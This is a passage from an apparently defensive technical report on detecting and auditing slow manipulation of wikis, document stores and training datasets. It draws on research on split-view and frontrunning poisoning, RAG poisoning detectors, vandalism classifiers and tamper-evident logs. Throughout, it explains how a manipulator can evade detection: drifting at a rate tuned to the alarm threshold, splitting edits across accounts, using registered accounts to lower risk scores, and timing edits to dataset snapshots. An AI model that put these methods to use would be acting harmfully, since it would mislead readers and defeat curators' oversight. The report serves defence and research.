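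The claim that a middling rate does the most harm also depends on how one measures harm. Both papers measure it as the rate multiplied by the delay. The 2026 paper also considers daily harm that rises more or less steeply with the rate, and finds that the worst drift is still at the edge of detectability as long as daily harm grows more slowly than the square of the rate. If daily harm grows with the square, the three drifts in the first table score 13, 4.3 and 0.25, and the crudest attack does the most harm.

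Attacks on traffic signals show the same pattern. *Detection and Mitigation of Attacks on Transportation Networks* (2018) measures how many vehicles fail to get through an intersection in the time it takes to detect an attack. This number rises steadily with the size of the attack, so in that example an attacker gains nothing by keeping the attack small to delay detection.

The opposite adjustment seems more realistic for a reference work, because people keep reading the distorted text for as long as it stands. If the distortion grows evenly until the alarm, its average size times the number of days roughly measures exposure, which is about 85 for the fast drift, 9,300 for the middle one and 32,000 for the slowest. But some slow drifts may never do practical harm. The heater page becomes dangerous when a retrieval system's answer changes from "no" to "yes", and a distortion that never gets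 that far may not mislead anyone about safety.

### Whom the assumptions favour

Most of the assumptions behind these figures favour the defender, so real delays are likely to be longer.

The formulas assume that the test is set for the actual size of the drift. A test set for a drift of 1 a day needs about 1,250 days to detect a real drift of 0.1, instead of 430, because scores still fall on average whenever the real drift is less than half the assumed one. Xie and colleagues describe tests that try every possible size and use whichever fits best. These generally cannot work from a single running total, so they need more computing. A compromise that takes little computing is to run several CUSUM tests side by side, each set for a different size of drift, but every extra test adds false alarms unless the thresholds are raised.

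The model also treats each day's noise as independent of the last. But honest edits come in clusters, such as after a product recall, and a cluster looks like manipulation. Suppose the correlation between one day's measurement and the next is 0.5, and halves with each further day. Over long periods, the variance of the total is then three times what it would be with independent noise, and the delay in detecting a drift of 0.1 rises from 430 days to roughly 800.

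A partial remedy is to score each observation against what the earlier ones predict. *Change, dependence, and discovery* (2025) recounts the statistician T. L. Lai's proof that CUSUM, used this way, remains close to the best possible test for dependent data when the false-alarm interval is long, provided the average evidence per observation settles to a steady value. Scoring observations this way requires a good model of how honest edits follow one another, which an organisation that has only just started to monitor its corpus is unlikely to have.

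Manipulation is also easier to detect when its rate is steady. CUSUM detects persistent change by keeping a running total, which falls back when a manipulator pauses between bursts of activity. *Real-Time Detection of Hybrid and Stealthy Cyber-Attacks in Smart Grid* (2018) analyses such intermittent attacks on electricity networks and warns that they are most effective where operators tolerate very few false alarms and therefore set a high threshold.

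The analysis favours the attacker mainly by assuming that they know the false-alarm interval. An outsider who edits a wiki usually knows neither this interval nor the threshold derived from it, and may choose a rate far from the most damaging one, although an employee could know both. The formula also slightly overstates the delay because it assumes that the running total is zero when the manipulation begins, when in practice it may already be partway to the threshold.

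### Ways to shorten the delay

The most direct remedy is to accept more false alarms. With 1,000 topics, cutting the average time between false alarms on each topic from ten years to one raises the total from about two a week to nineteen, and cuts the greatest possible damage from 46 to 15. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how long each investigation takes. If checking an alarm takes ten minutes, nineteen a week is about three hours' work, but if it takes a day, the organisation needs four full-time investigators.

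Engineers who protect industrial equipment face the same choice. Urbina, Cardenas and colleagues (2016), in *Limiting The Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, proposed judging detectors by how much harm an undetected attacker can do at a given level of false alarms. Their experiments on real control systems and test rigs showed that combining and configuring detectors well can reduce this harm in several cases. *A Bayesian Nash equilibrium-based moving target defense against stealthy sensor attacks* (2021) suggests changing the false-alarm interval at random, so that quiet periods alternate with more sensitive ones. This would make it harder for a manipulator to pick the ideal rate. Both papers concern sensors in physical systems, so these methods would need separate trials on a corpus.

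Where possible, reducing the noise is a better way to limit damage than accepting more false alarms. The greatest possible damage is proportional to the standard deviation of the measurements, so halving the standard deviation halves that damage. A defender would have to accept four times as many false alarms to get the same reduction. If part of the noise comes from a program that rates the slant of each edit inconsistently, averaging several ratings of each edit will reduce it. Averaging does not reduce the noise from honest disagreement between editors, so some noise will remain.

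Pooling signals can help even more if the campaign affects all of them. Suppose 25 pages on one subject have independent noise, and each drifts by 0.1 a day. Their rescaled sum drifts by 0.5 a day, which cuts the detection delay from 430 days to 41. But if the manipulator changes only one of the 25 pages, the pooled drift is 0.02 and the delay rises to about 1,860 days. A sensible defender would therefore monitor both the individual pages and the group, and allow for the extra false alarms.

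Pooling signals also requires trusting their sources. *Byzantine Fault Tolerant Distributed Quickest Change Detection* (2013) studies networks of sensors that report to a central CUSUM test. An attacker who controls even one sensor can use a simple attack to make the detection delay grow in proportion to the false-alarm interval rather than to its logarithm. The paper presents tests that resist such sensors, but a defender who just adds up every signal lacks that protection. A wiki faces an equivalent danger if its detection measure counts contributions from the manipulator's own accounts as independent evidence that nothing is wrong.

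Finally, an organisation can limit how much any one source may change. Limiting the speed of change helps little. With a ten-year interval, a cap of 0.02 a day on how fast a source can shift a topic lowers the greatest damage only from 46 to 37, because slow manipulators already make their changes gradually. A limit on the total amount works better. If no source can move a topic by more than 10 without independent review, no single source can do more than 10 units of damage, even if the alarm never sounds. However, honest experts who write most of what a corpus has on their subject will face extra review. Manipulators can get around the limit by opening more accounts, but each additional account gives them another chance to leave a link between them.

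## Keeping a record of changes that can be audited

An alarm may come years after a campaign begins, and investigators can use only the records kept at the time. With a ten-year false-alarm interval, the most damaging drift runs for about 850 days before the alarm, and the Portland edits allegedly continued for eight years. Staff cannot tell which changes are important as they arrive, so they have to store all of them.

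Organisations may also misjudge what they see at first. *AI Data Security* (2025), published by the US National Security Agency and partner agencies in America, Britain, Australia and New Zealand, advises that slow changes in an AI system's data or output are more likely to be ordinary drift, while abrupt changes are more likely to be an attack. This is probably right on average, but an organisation that follows the rule will dismiss a slow campaign in its first months and need the old records later.

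### What to store for each change

Wiki software already keeps much of what an investigator needs. An export of the Debian Wiki's *Main Page* shows that MediaWiki, the program behind Wikipedia, stores each version's number, the number of its parent version, the time, the contributor, the comment, the size and the full text. The export has no field for a reviewer, the contents of a cited source, or anything later made from the page.

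Here is a fuller record for the April edit to the invented heater page, which removed the carbon monoxide figure.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Change | Number 4 on the page "Veskar 40", following number 3 |
| Time | 14 April, 10:32 |
| Author | Account 5121, opened 2 February; network address in a separate store |
| Text before | "A national testing laboratory measured 180 parts per million after one hour and advised against all indoor use." |
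| Text after | "A national testing laboratory advised against all indoor use." |
| Stated reason | "Figure not in cited source" |
| Cited source | Trade magazine article, copy saved 9 March |
| Earlier source | Laboratory report, removed by change 3, copy saved 1 January |
| Reviewer | Staff member 7, accepted at 11:05 |
| Derived items | Passage 88,213 in the search index; May snapshot; fine-tuning set 12 |
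| Previous record's hash | 52bf |

The saved copy of the laboratory report is the most useful entry because it lets anyone see that the figure had a good source until a month earlier, even though the link is dead. The derived items make up the lineage, which staff will need when they repair the corpus. The NSA and its partners recommend that people digitally sign each revision they make to data, and that the database store it as a new entry instead of overwriting the old one. Signatures suit a company's staff, but on a public wiki they would identify only an account.

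### Hashes, chains and trees

In the Croatian case, a checkuser fabricated the technical data he was responsible for. An administrator with database access could just as easily alter old edit records, for instance to attribute a change to someone else.

The standard protection is a cryptographic hash, a short code that a program calculates from a text of any length. Changing even one letter of the text changes the code, and finding a second text with the same code should be impossible in practice. SHA-256, a common method, produces codes of 64 characters. The four-character codes below are invented examples.

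In a hash chain, the program calculates each record's hash from the record and the hash before it.

| Record | Input to the hash | Hash |
|---|---|---|
| January | January record | 7c1e |
| February | February record and 7c1e | a930 |
| March | March record and a930 | 52bf |
| April | April record and 52bf | e40d |

If someone later changes the author's name in the March record, its hash is no longer 52bf, and the April hash no longer matches either. The forger could recalculate both hashes and every later one, so the chain protects the history only if someone outside the forger's control has kept a copy of a recent hash.

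Checking one old record against the latest hash also means working through every record in between. A Merkle tree avoids this by hashing the records in pairs, then the pairs in pairs, until a single hash, the root, covers everything. This is the tree after seven months:

```
                    root
                /          \
         Jan–Apr            May–Jul
         /     \            /     \
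   Jan–Feb   Mar–Apr   May–Jun    Jul
    /   \     /   \     /   \
  Jan   Feb Mar   Apr May   Jun
```

To prove that the April record is in the log, the operator gives the auditor the hashes for March, January–February and May–July. The auditor hashes the April record and combines the result with the March hash, then the January–February hash, then the May–July hash. If the final hash equals the root, the record is in the log. *VCT* (2026) builds on a design by Crosby and Wallach, who showed that the size of such proofs grows with the logarithm of the number of records. For a log of 150 million edits, a proof needs at most 28 hashes, which take up less than a kilobyte.

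The tree also lets an auditor check that records have only been added to the log, not changed or removed. An auditor who saved the January–April hash at the end of April needs only the May–July hash to confirm that the July root still covers the same first four records.

The best-known logs of this kind hold the certificates that websites use to prove their identity to browsers. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling explain in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* that the logs allow a site's owner to notice a false certificate but do not stop anyone from issuing one. They also warn that a dishonest operator could show different versions of a log to different people. An organisation can reduce that risk by publishing each root somewhere everyone sees the same one, such as a public blockchain.

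Ali and Cassioli (2026), in *Structure-Aware Merkle Trees for Tamper-Localizable Dataset and Model Integrity*, describe a way to locate changes in a dataset, which is useful for a fine-tuning stream. A single hash of a whole file shows only that something in it has changed. Their prototype hashes every cell of a table separately, so someone with an authentic copy can find the exact cell that changed. In their example, a developer learns that an altered training set had two false labels, not thousands, and needs only minor retraining. The prototype found every change in tests on small, artificial files, as it should by design. On the widest table, with 30 columns, it took about 30 times as long as a tree with one hash per row, but still only a fifth of a second.

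An auditable log does not detect slow manipulation by itself. All twelve heater edits could be logged in the right order and under the right account names. The log would prove that nobody had rewritten the history since, but not that the edits were fair or the author honest. If the Croatian checkuser had entered invented data on the first day, a log would have preserved it. Ali and Cassioli add that an entry on a public blockchain proves only that the holder of some key made it, so an auditor must find out from another source whose key it is.

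### Pages that change after indexing

Many corpora consist partly of links, and a log of changes to the corpus doesn't cover changes to the linked content. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, studied ten image datasets that their makers distribute as lists of web addresses with captions. Each user downloads the images, sometimes years later. When a site's domain name expires, anyone can buy it and serve different images from the same addresses. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the maker and the user see different content. For $60 they could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, which has about 400 million images. In a local test they replaced 1,000 of its images, and their attempts to make a trained model misclassify a chosen picture succeeded 60% of the time.

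Researchers proposed that dataset makers publish a hash of every item, so that a user's download program can discard anything that no longer matches. Six datasets then added hashes, and the researchers gave the most popular download program an option to check them. But a later version of their paper lists three large datasets that came out after the first version, all without hashes.

Part of the reason may be that pages also change for harmless reasons. Of the 3.3 million images in Conceptual Captions, an older dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million had the same hash as in 2018. A strict hash check would have rejected 62% of the surviving images, mostly because someone had resized or re-encoded them. The researchers also looked for signs of a real attack on this dataset and on LAION-400M and found none.

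When a document store copies supplier manuals or public web pages, a changed hash is a reason to compare the two versions, not evidence of manipulation. The comparison requires the old text, so the store should save a dated copy of every external page it draws on, as far as copyright permits. Hashing only the main text, without menus and advertisements, will remove many pointless mismatches.

### Edits timed to a snapshot

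Carlini and colleagues also described frontrunning, in which an attacker edits a page just before a snapshot, so the snapshot captures the edit even if editors quickly revert it. At the time of the study, Wikimedia archived the English Wikipedia on the 1st and 20th of each month, and its programs worked through the articles in a fixed order at a steady speed. The researchers could usually use past snapshots to predict, to within about half an hour, when a program would reach an article. About 32% of reverts came more than an hour after the bad edit. The researchers estimated that an attacker could have put false text into the archived copies of 6.5% of English articles, and of as many as 25% in one smaller language edition.

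The researchers estimated these figures from old edit logs and did not try the attack. An attacker who edited hundreds of thousands of pages in a day would soon lose their accounts, so the figures are a better guide to how exposed a single chosen page was than to how much of Wikipedia anyone could poison.

They proposed making the timing unpredictable or delaying publication. If the programs visited articles in random order over 24 hours, about 90% of articles would be safe from a mistimed edit. If Wikimedia instead held each snapshot for a day and applied trusted editors' reverts to it, it would remove 90% of bad edits, compared with 50% if it waited five minutes.

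Wikimedia has since changed its snapshots, apparently for other reasons. In January 2026 it decided to publish them only once a month, according to *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026), a task in Wikimedia Phabricator, its public task tracker. It also released new files drawn from a central history table, which another task in the tracker describes as updated daily from a feed of page changes. This differs from the slow crawl that Carlini and colleagues timed, but the crawl may still matter because the staff said they had no plans to drop the old system's file of current articles. Neither task mentions a random order or a delay for review.

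Slow manipulation does not need such timing. 4hgoat's rewrite was still in place on 1 October 2026, a week before its removal, so any snapshot taken that day would have contained it. A day's delay would not have kept it out, nor would it have kept out any of the heater edits, because nobody reverted them. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that both timing defences depend on a curator who can recognise a bad edit.

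Developers who train on Wikipedia should therefore keep their own dated copies. Researchers uploaded Wikimedia Foundation's *Wikipedia XML revision history data dumps (stub-meta-history.xml.gz) from 20 April 2017* to a public archive because the foundation deleted its dumps after about six months. Downloading the full history later does not quite replace a dated copy. In Wikimedia Phabricator's *Document edit history shift*, a researcher notes that the stored history is "not entirely immutable" and that nobody has documented how it changes. The new history files also have faults, such as duplicate rows, that someone comparing two copies could mistake for tampering.

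### Tracing words back to edits

A busy page may have thousands of versions, too many to read in order. WikiWho, a program by Fabian Flöck and Maribel Acosta, attributes each word on a page to the edit that introduced it. It processes the versions by date, comparing each with all earlier ones. A word that disappears and later returns keeps its first author, so an editor who restores a page after vandalism does not get credit for writing it. *TokTrack* (Flöck, 2017) reports that 95% of WikiWho's attributions are correct, against about 50% for an older program in a small sample. The Wikimedia Foundation offers a browser extension, *Who Wrote That?*, that uses WikiWho to show who wrote any passage a reader clicks on.

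Tracing who wrote the current text helps reveal slow campaigns because it adds up small contributions. If three accounts had made four edits each to the heater page, none of the edits would stand out in the page history, but those accounts would make up almost all of a list of who wrote the current wording of each safety claim. An investigator could then produce the same list for hundreds of pages.

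The results need checking before anyone accuses an editor. In 2026 a contributor to Wikimedia Phabricator showed that WikiWho's live service attributed a word in an article on a Yeah Yeah Yeahs record to an edit from March 2026, although the word had been there since 2003. A newer version of the program gave different results from the live service for 14% of the article's 7,999 words.

Surviving words are also the wrong evidence for a campaign of deletions, and five of the heater edits only delete. TokTrack, Flöck's dataset for the English Wikipedia, helps because it also lists the edits that removed or restored each word. Joubert (2026), in *WPTokens*, takes a different approach for the French edition and follows whole sentences, links and references through 153.6 million versions. Each keeps its identifier as long as at least half of it, roughly, survives an edit. Three of the heater edits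 would appear as the history of one sentence:

- January: "Doctors have traced 14 poisonings to the heater, two of them fatal."
- July: "Doctors have reported 14 poisonings involving the heater, two of them fatal."
- August: "Doctors have reported 14 poisonings involving the heater."
- September: "Doctors have reported several incidents involving the heater."

Each step changes little, but the first and last versions of a sentence can be compared directly. WPTokens also records when a sentence moves, so an investigator could see if someone had pushed criticism further down a page, as Portland's alleged contractor did. Joubert has not yet tested the matching rule against human judgements, so there is no accuracy figure to compare with WikiWho's. The sentence histories leave out edits that someone fully reverted, and the reverts themselves, so an investigator of repeated restorations like 4hgoat's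 would have to use the separate table of versions.

### Storage, privacy and deletion

Storage is a minor cost for most organisations. A store with 1,000 changes a day and 10 kilobytes per record would add less than 4 gigabytes a year, not counting saved copies of sources. Joubert's database for the whole French Wikipedia takes up about 304 gigabytes. Costs become serious for a very large public log. Aas (2025), in *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs*, puts the yearly cloud bill for the certificate logs of Let's Encrypt, a free certificate issuer, at close to a million dollars. The main cause was keeping the logs in relational databases, which held 7 to 10 terabytes for each half-year. Let's Encrypt has moved to logs made of fixed files, which are much cheaper to store and serve.

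It is difficult to keep an auditable record while protecting contributors' privacy. The details that best connect a manipulator's accounts, such as network addresses, are also personal data about every honest contributor. The history of the French Wikipedia contains the addresses of 7.3 million unregistered contributors. The law or an organisation's own policy may require it to delete such data, which an append-only log is designed to prevent.

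A common compromise is to keep personal data outside the log and put only a hash of it inside, so that the organisation can delete the data without breaking the chain. A plain hash of an IPv4 address offers little protection, though, because a computer can try all of the roughly 4.3 billion possible addresses. The program should therefore add a long random number to each address before hashing it, and the organisation should delete that number together with the address.

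Deletion still destroys evidence. If an organisation erases network addresses after a year and detects a campaign on its 850th day, it has lost the addresses for the first 57% of the campaign. Keeping everyone's data for a decade would be hard to justify for an ordinary company manual. A more proportionate rule would be to keep addresses briefly by default and longer for the few topics where a distortion could hurt someone, provided contributors know about the rule.

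## Screening and holding each change on arrival

An organisation can screen each change as it arrives. A program scores how likely the change is to be harmful, then rejects it or sends it to a reviewer if the score passes a threshold. This works well against crude damage but poorly against slow manipulation, because the program scores each change on its own. An organisation can also hold changes, which means hiding them, or showing them only briefly, until someone has checked them.

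### Wikipedia's vandalism classifiers

ClueBot NG, a program run by volunteers, has reverted vandalism on the English Wikipedia since 2010. It compares the words an edit adds with those in past vandalism and past good edits, and a neural network combines the result with other statistics about the edit. It learned from edits that people had labelled as vandalism or not. According to Wikipedia's *User:ClueBot NG*, it catches about 40% of vandalism at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and caught about 55% at an older setting of 0.25%. These figures come from a random sample of edits, each reviewed by at least two people. In Wikipedia's *Bots/Requests for approval/ClueBot NG/Trial 2* (2010), a developer wrote that most of the good edits it wrongly reverted were poor in some way and shared traits with vandalism. The twelve edits to the heater page have no such traits.

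ORES, a later scoring service from the Wikimedia Foundation, learned from sample edits that volunteers had labelled as damaging or harmless. It used features such as swear words, the amount of text added and the age of the account. Wikimedia's current revert-risk models learn from past reverts instead, so they need no hand labelling. One version covers every language edition and relies mainly on data about the edit and the editor. A multilingual version covers 47 languages and also uses a language model to process the changed text.

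*Fair multilingual vandalism detection system for Wikipedia* (2023) compares the multilingual model with ORES. Given one edit that editors reverted and one that they left alone, the multilingual model scores the reverted edit higher 88% of the time, against 84% for ORES. With a threshold low enough to catch three-quarters of the reverted edits, only 28% of the flagged edits were reverted. The strongest feature is whether the editor was anonymous, so a manipulator can lower the score just by opening an account.

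Wikimedia also offers Automoderator, a tool that automatically reverts edits whose score passes a threshold chosen by each wiki. Since November 2025, wikis have been able to run it on the multilingual model. A notice on Wikimedia Phabricator limited the threshold to between 0.85 and 1 and advised starting at about 0.99. The right setting varies between wikis. In early 2026, Wikimedia Phabricator's *Quantitative analysis comparing anti-vandalism bots and Automoderator* tested a threshold of 0.87, which earlier work on the Indonesian Wikipedia had linked to an error rate of about 1%. In one week on the Simple English Wikipedia, the tool would have reverted about 580 of 4,508 edits, while people and programs together had reverted only 509. On the Romanian Wikipedia, which already used the model with a threshold of 0.95, editors undid 1.7% of the automatic reverts. A company that adopts such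 a model should therefore choose its threshold by testing the model on its own documents.

These programs revert only some bad edits. In a Wikimedia study of articles about an election, described on Wikimedia Phabricator, ClueBot NG reverted 10% of the English Wikipedia edits that the study classed as low-quality. Editors and programs together reverted 82% of them, typically within three minutes, while the median time to revert for all reverted edits was four to five hours. 4hgoat's rewrite of the page on Amish Shah stayed up for two and a half weeks.

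### What past reverts teach a model

Wikimedia's *Machine learning models/Proposed/Language-agnostic revert risk* describes a model for finding edits that might be reverted, whether or not the editor meant well. In its training data, reverted edits count as bad and the rest as good. All twelve heater edits stayed, so they would count as good, and a model that perfectly matched reviewers' decisions would let them through.

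The accuracy figures have the same gap, because they count an error when the model disagrees with the reviewers but not when both miss something. A rise from 84% to 88% means the new model predicts reviewers' decisions better, but it may be no better at detecting slow manipulation. The training data for the multilingual model also leave out edit wars, in which editors repeatedly revert one another. Excluding them makes sense for learning about vandalism, but repeated restorations were among the clearest signs of the 4hgoat network.

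Regular retraining doesn't solve the problem. A Wikimedia Phabricator request to deploy a newer model recommends retraining it every month, or at least every year. This helps the model keep up with new forms of vandalism, but each round also adds recently accepted manipulation to the training data as examples of good edits. A campaign of 163 edits would make no difference on the English Wikipedia, with about 4.5 million human edits a month, but in a company knowledge base with a few hundred changes a month, it could teach the model to treat the campaign's style as normal.

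An organisation could relabel the edits from confirmed campaigns, but those are mostly the careless campaigns, and many of their edits are the same as edits that honest people make. For example, deleting a figure because the cited source does not contain it is usually correct, so a model that learned to flag such deletions would mostly flag correct edits.

A model may also not cover every kind of change a manipulator can make. *Graph-Linguistic Fusion* (2025) describes a revert-risk model for Wikidata, Wikimedia's database of structured facts. The model does not cover changes to qualifiers, which add details such as dates to a fact, or to ranks, which mark some values as preferred over others. A manipulator could therefore change which value Wikidata prefers without editing the values themselves. The paper warns against relying too heavily on automatic detection and notes that bad actors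 could use the open code and data to design edits that get past the model.

### Detectors for document stores

Programs that screen documents for a retrieval system mostly look for planted text. They rely on four main signals:

- **Distance from the centre.** The program averages the vectors of all documents in the store and measures how far the new document lies from that average, as 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. A text written to match one particular question may lie unusually far away.
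- **Rare vocabulary.** The program calculates how rare the document's words are, on average, in the rest of the store.
- **Contradiction.** A language model judges whether the document contradicts other documents, or whether its first half contradicts its second.
- **Odd structure.** The program looks for long stretches of capitals, repeated text and phrases that tell the model to ignore its other instructions.

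How well a signal works depends heavily on what the store is about. In *Semantic Chameleon*, Thornton (2026) planted pairs of documents about hacking in two collections, one of encyclopaedia articles and one of posts from a computer security forum. One document in each pair looked harmless and the other contained the dangerous instructions. The table gives the best F1 score for each signal, which is 1 if the detector finds every planted document without a false alarm and 0 if it finds none.

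| Signal | Encyclopaedia | Security forum |
|---|---|---|
| Rare vocabulary | 0.400 | 0.010 |
| Distance from the centre | 0.182 | 0.014 |
| Documents that unusually often turn up together | 0.182 | 0.003 |
| Retrieval mainly for sensitive questions | 0.632 | 0.171 |

Words such as "bypass" and "injection" stand out in an encyclopaedia but are common on a security forum. The last signal is the most robust because it depends on which questions retrieve a document, not on the document's wording. It measures the share of a document's retrievals in the test that come from sensitive questions. However, it cannot screen a document on arrival, because the system must first answer some questions.

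These results are rough, because Thornton compared the two collections with only nine attacks on each. One figure also conflicts with the table. Thornton reports that the vocabulary signal found two-thirds of the planted documents on the security forum at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, or about 68 false alarms. That would imply an F1 score of at least 0.1, ten times the score in the table. The large difference between the collections is still plausible, and it suggests that detection would be difficult in a manufacturer's document store. A store full of heater manuals has many sentences about carbon monoxide, recalls and open windows, so none of the heater edits would look unusual there. The last signal wouldn't help either, since people asking about safety would have retrieved the heater page before the campaign too.

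Giri, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy RAG*, combined several signals in one program that checks documents when a retrieval system finds them, though an organisation could also run the document checks before indexing. It calculates a trust score,

T = 0.4F + 0.35C + 0.25(1 − P),

where F measures how well the documents support the model's answer, C how well they agree with one another, and P how likely they are to contain poison. The program distrusts the result if T is below 0.5. It also cuts T by up to 40% when P is above 0.7, because otherwise even a strong sign of poison could not outweigh high scores for F and C.

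The researchers altered 30% of the documents in two collections, a set of general-knowledge questions and a set of 40 rules for writing secure software. The table shows the share of altered documents that the program caught.

| Alteration | General knowledge | Secure-coding rules |
|---|---|---|
| Added an instruction to override other text | 100% | 100% |
| Added a contradicting statement | 53% | 0% |
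| Added false qualifiers or hedging | 20% | 0% |
| Swapped names or numbers in place | 0% | 58% |
| A mixture of all four | 40% | 8% |

The false qualifiers most closely resemble the heater edits, and the program caught three out of 15 in one collection and none in the other. Swapped names and numbers were easier to catch among the coding rules because a wrong identifier conflicts with other rules, but 71% of the alarms in that test were false. On a third collection, of claims for fact-checking, the program was right 73% of the time, compared with 85% for simply trusting every document.

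The program may not have caused all the misses, since Giri and colleagues counted an altered document as missed even if the retrieval system never returned it. The samples are also small, so the true rate behind the 20% could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 45%. But the researchers have a good explanation for the pattern. An injected instruction leaves traces in the text and pushed P to about 0.99, while a swapped name leaves hardly any and P stayed around 0.32. Adjusting the threshold would not solve this, and the researchers conclude that the program needs knowledge of the world beyond the documents. None of their alterations only deleted text, whereas five of the heater edits do.

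Detectors based on surface features do badly even against crude bursts of planted documents. Zhang and colleagues tested two filters against the attack that succeeded on 62% of questions. A filter for text to which a language model assigns low probability reduced the success rate only to 60%, and a filter for vectors of unusual length reduced it only to 61%. TrustRAG, a defence that combines filtering with other changes to the system, reduced it to 5%, but the benchmark tested it only against planted texts.

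Checking each change against its source provides some of the outside knowledge that these programs lack. A reviewer or a language model can compare the new wording with the saved copy of the cited page, which would expose an invented number or a claim that the source does not support. But the April edit to the heater page would pass this check unless the comparison also included the laboratory report that the page had stopped citing in March.

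### The odds on 163 changes

Suppose a screening program flags 1% of honest changes and 2% of manipulative ones. A campaign of 163 changes, the number that accounts in the 4hgoat network made, would produce about 3.3 flags on average. The same number of honest changes would produce about 1.6.

A reviewer who sees changes one at a time cannot use this difference. If one change in 1,000 is manipulative, a flag raises the probability that a change is manipulative from 0.1% to 0.2%. About 499 out of 500 flagged changes are honest, so a reviewer who checks one and finds it well sourced reasonably accepts it. The other 160 or so changes in the campaign never reach the reviewer. The program has a 78% chance of flagging none of the twelve edits to the heater page.

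The organisation can do better by counting flags across all changes made by linked accounts. The table shows how often a set of 163 changes would reach a given number of flags, assuming the program flags each change independently.

| Alarm at | Honest sets that set off the alarm | Campaigns caught |
|---|---|---|
| 3 flags | 22% | 64% |
| 4 flags | 8% | 41% |
| 5 flags | 2.5% | 23% |

Even if the organisation knew exactly which changes belong together, the flags would still be weak evidence. It would need about 1,700 changes from each group to catch 90% of campaigns while accusing only 1% of honest groups.

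The raw scores could be much more useful than the flags. A flag records only whether a score exceeded the threshold, so a change just below it counts the same as a perfectly harmless one. If the scores follow a normal distribution and manipulation raises all of them slightly, a rise in the flag rate from 1% to 2% corresponds to an increase of 0.27 standard deviations in the average score. An alarm based on the average of all 163 scores would then catch about 88% of campaigns while wrongly accusing 1% of honest groups. The organisation should therefore save the score of every change, including those that pass screening easily. If it copies text from Wikipedia, it may be able to save Wikimedia's scores too. According to Wikimedia Phabricator, engineers chose in 2026 to put the predictions of Wikimedia's different revert-risk models into separate data streams.

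However, the calculation assumes that manipulative changes score higher on average, and a careful manipulator's changes may score lower. Models that learned from past reverts give low scores to neutral, well-sourced edits from registered accounts. If a campaign consists of such edits, averaging its scores makes it look better than honest editors.

### Holding items until someone has checked them

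Checking takes time, and a store that publishes changes immediately exposes readers to them in the meantime. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded Provisional Visibility*, designed a system that limits this exposure. Each new item in the store is in one of four states:

1. **Provisional.** The item is visible as soon as it arrives, and a timer starts.
2. **Trusted.** The item stays visible because a verifier, such as a detection program, approved both its source and its content before the deadline.
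3. **Hidden.** The deadline passed without an approval, so searches no longer return the item. If the verifier approves it later, it becomes trusted.
4. **Revoked.** New evidence has led staff or a program to withdraw an item that the verifier had approved.

An unapproved item can stay visible for no longer than the deadline plus the time the database takes to hide it. This limit holds only if the timer does not wait for the verifier. In a test with a large verification backlog, items stayed visible for about one deadline when the timer ran independently, but for 50 deadlines when it had to wait in the verifier's queue.

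The researchers tested the system on 600 newsgroup posts, with planted passages designed to be retrieved for certain questions. When the verifier was several seconds behind and there was no deadline, the system retrieved planted passages a median of 34 times before the verifier caught up. A one-second deadline reduced the median to 7, and a two-second deadline reduced it to 14. When the verifier kept up with new arrivals, the median was 3 with or without the deadline.

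A store that checks every item before showing it would have had no poisoned retrievals, but honest items would have appeared after 6.3 seconds instead of within 3 milliseconds. The deadline also affected honest contributors. Under the backlog, all six honest items in each test reached the deadline and disappeared, typically for about five seconds, and one of them had not come back when the test ended. An attacker might exploit this by submitting many harmless changes to slow the verifier down, so that other people's updates disappear. Xu and colleagues considered only attackers who supply up to 5% of new items.

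The fall from 34 to 7 also depends on a verifier that makes no mistakes. The detector the researchers built caught 125 of 128 passages written in the style it had been tuned on, but only 4 of 64 written in another style. It also rejected 65 of 320 honest items. In a simulation with 300 new items, it wrongly approved 38 planted passages, all of which were still visible at the end. A deadline limits how long a store shows unchecked material, but it has no effect on material that has passed the check, as all the heater edits would have.

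The experiment dealt with new documents and lasted seconds, while a company might hold changes to its manuals for days. Edits to existing pages also need a different rule. If nobody has checked an edit by the deadline, the store should go back to the last approved version of the page. If the system hid the whole page, a manipulator could make a safety warning disappear by submitting an edit that nobody had time to check.

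### Reviewing held changes together

A 30-day hold on every edit would only delay the heater campaign by a month. A reviewer who examined the April edit in May would find the same good reason for it. A hold can help when new evidence arrives before it ends. A three-week hold might have kept 4hgoat's rewrite off Shah's page, provided that administrators had still identified the accounts in that time. But the Portland edits allegedly continued for longer than any practical hold would last.

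Holding is more useful if the organisation uses the delay to collect changes and review them as a group. Suppose the heater page's owner publishes changes once a quarter, after comparing the last approved version with the proposed one. The reviewer would then see these changes:

| Quarter | Combined change |
|---|---|
| January to March | "Dangerous" gas levels in closed rooms become "raised" levels in poorly ventilated ones, and a trade magazine replaces the laboratory report |
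| April to June | The measured figure and the laboratory's advice against indoor use go, and advice to open a window comes in |
| July to September | "Traced 14 poisonings to the heater, two of them fatal" becomes "reported several incidents involving the heater" |
| October to December | The maker's denial and the failed safety tests go, and the recall becomes voluntary |

The reasons for the individual edits justify the combined changes less well. The weak source for the two deaths was a reason to look for a better one, but it does not explain why the number of poisonings should also be removed. A reviewer in June would notice that instructions for using the heater indoors had replaced a warning against doing so, though the same reviewer might have approved each edit on its own.

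Reviewing a page's changes in batches works only if the campaign edits that page several times. If a manipulator makes one edit on each of 163 pages, each page's batch contains only one suspicious change, so the organisation also needs to group changes by author and by topic. Batching also delays honest corrections, by up to three months in this example. The owner could publish new safety warnings immediately and hold only edits that remove or soften them. This would let a competitor add false warnings about the heater, so someone should still check each new warning within a day or so.

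## Linking accounts and sources that act together

Grouping changes by author makes weak evidence stronger, but a manipulator can prevent this by dividing the work between accounts. In the screening example, an alarm based on the average score of 163 changes caught about 88% of campaigns. If nine accounts each made a ninth of those changes, the same alarm, applied to each account separately, would have only about a 12% chance of catching a given account. An organisation that can link the nine accounts can average their scores together and restore the detection rate to about 88%.

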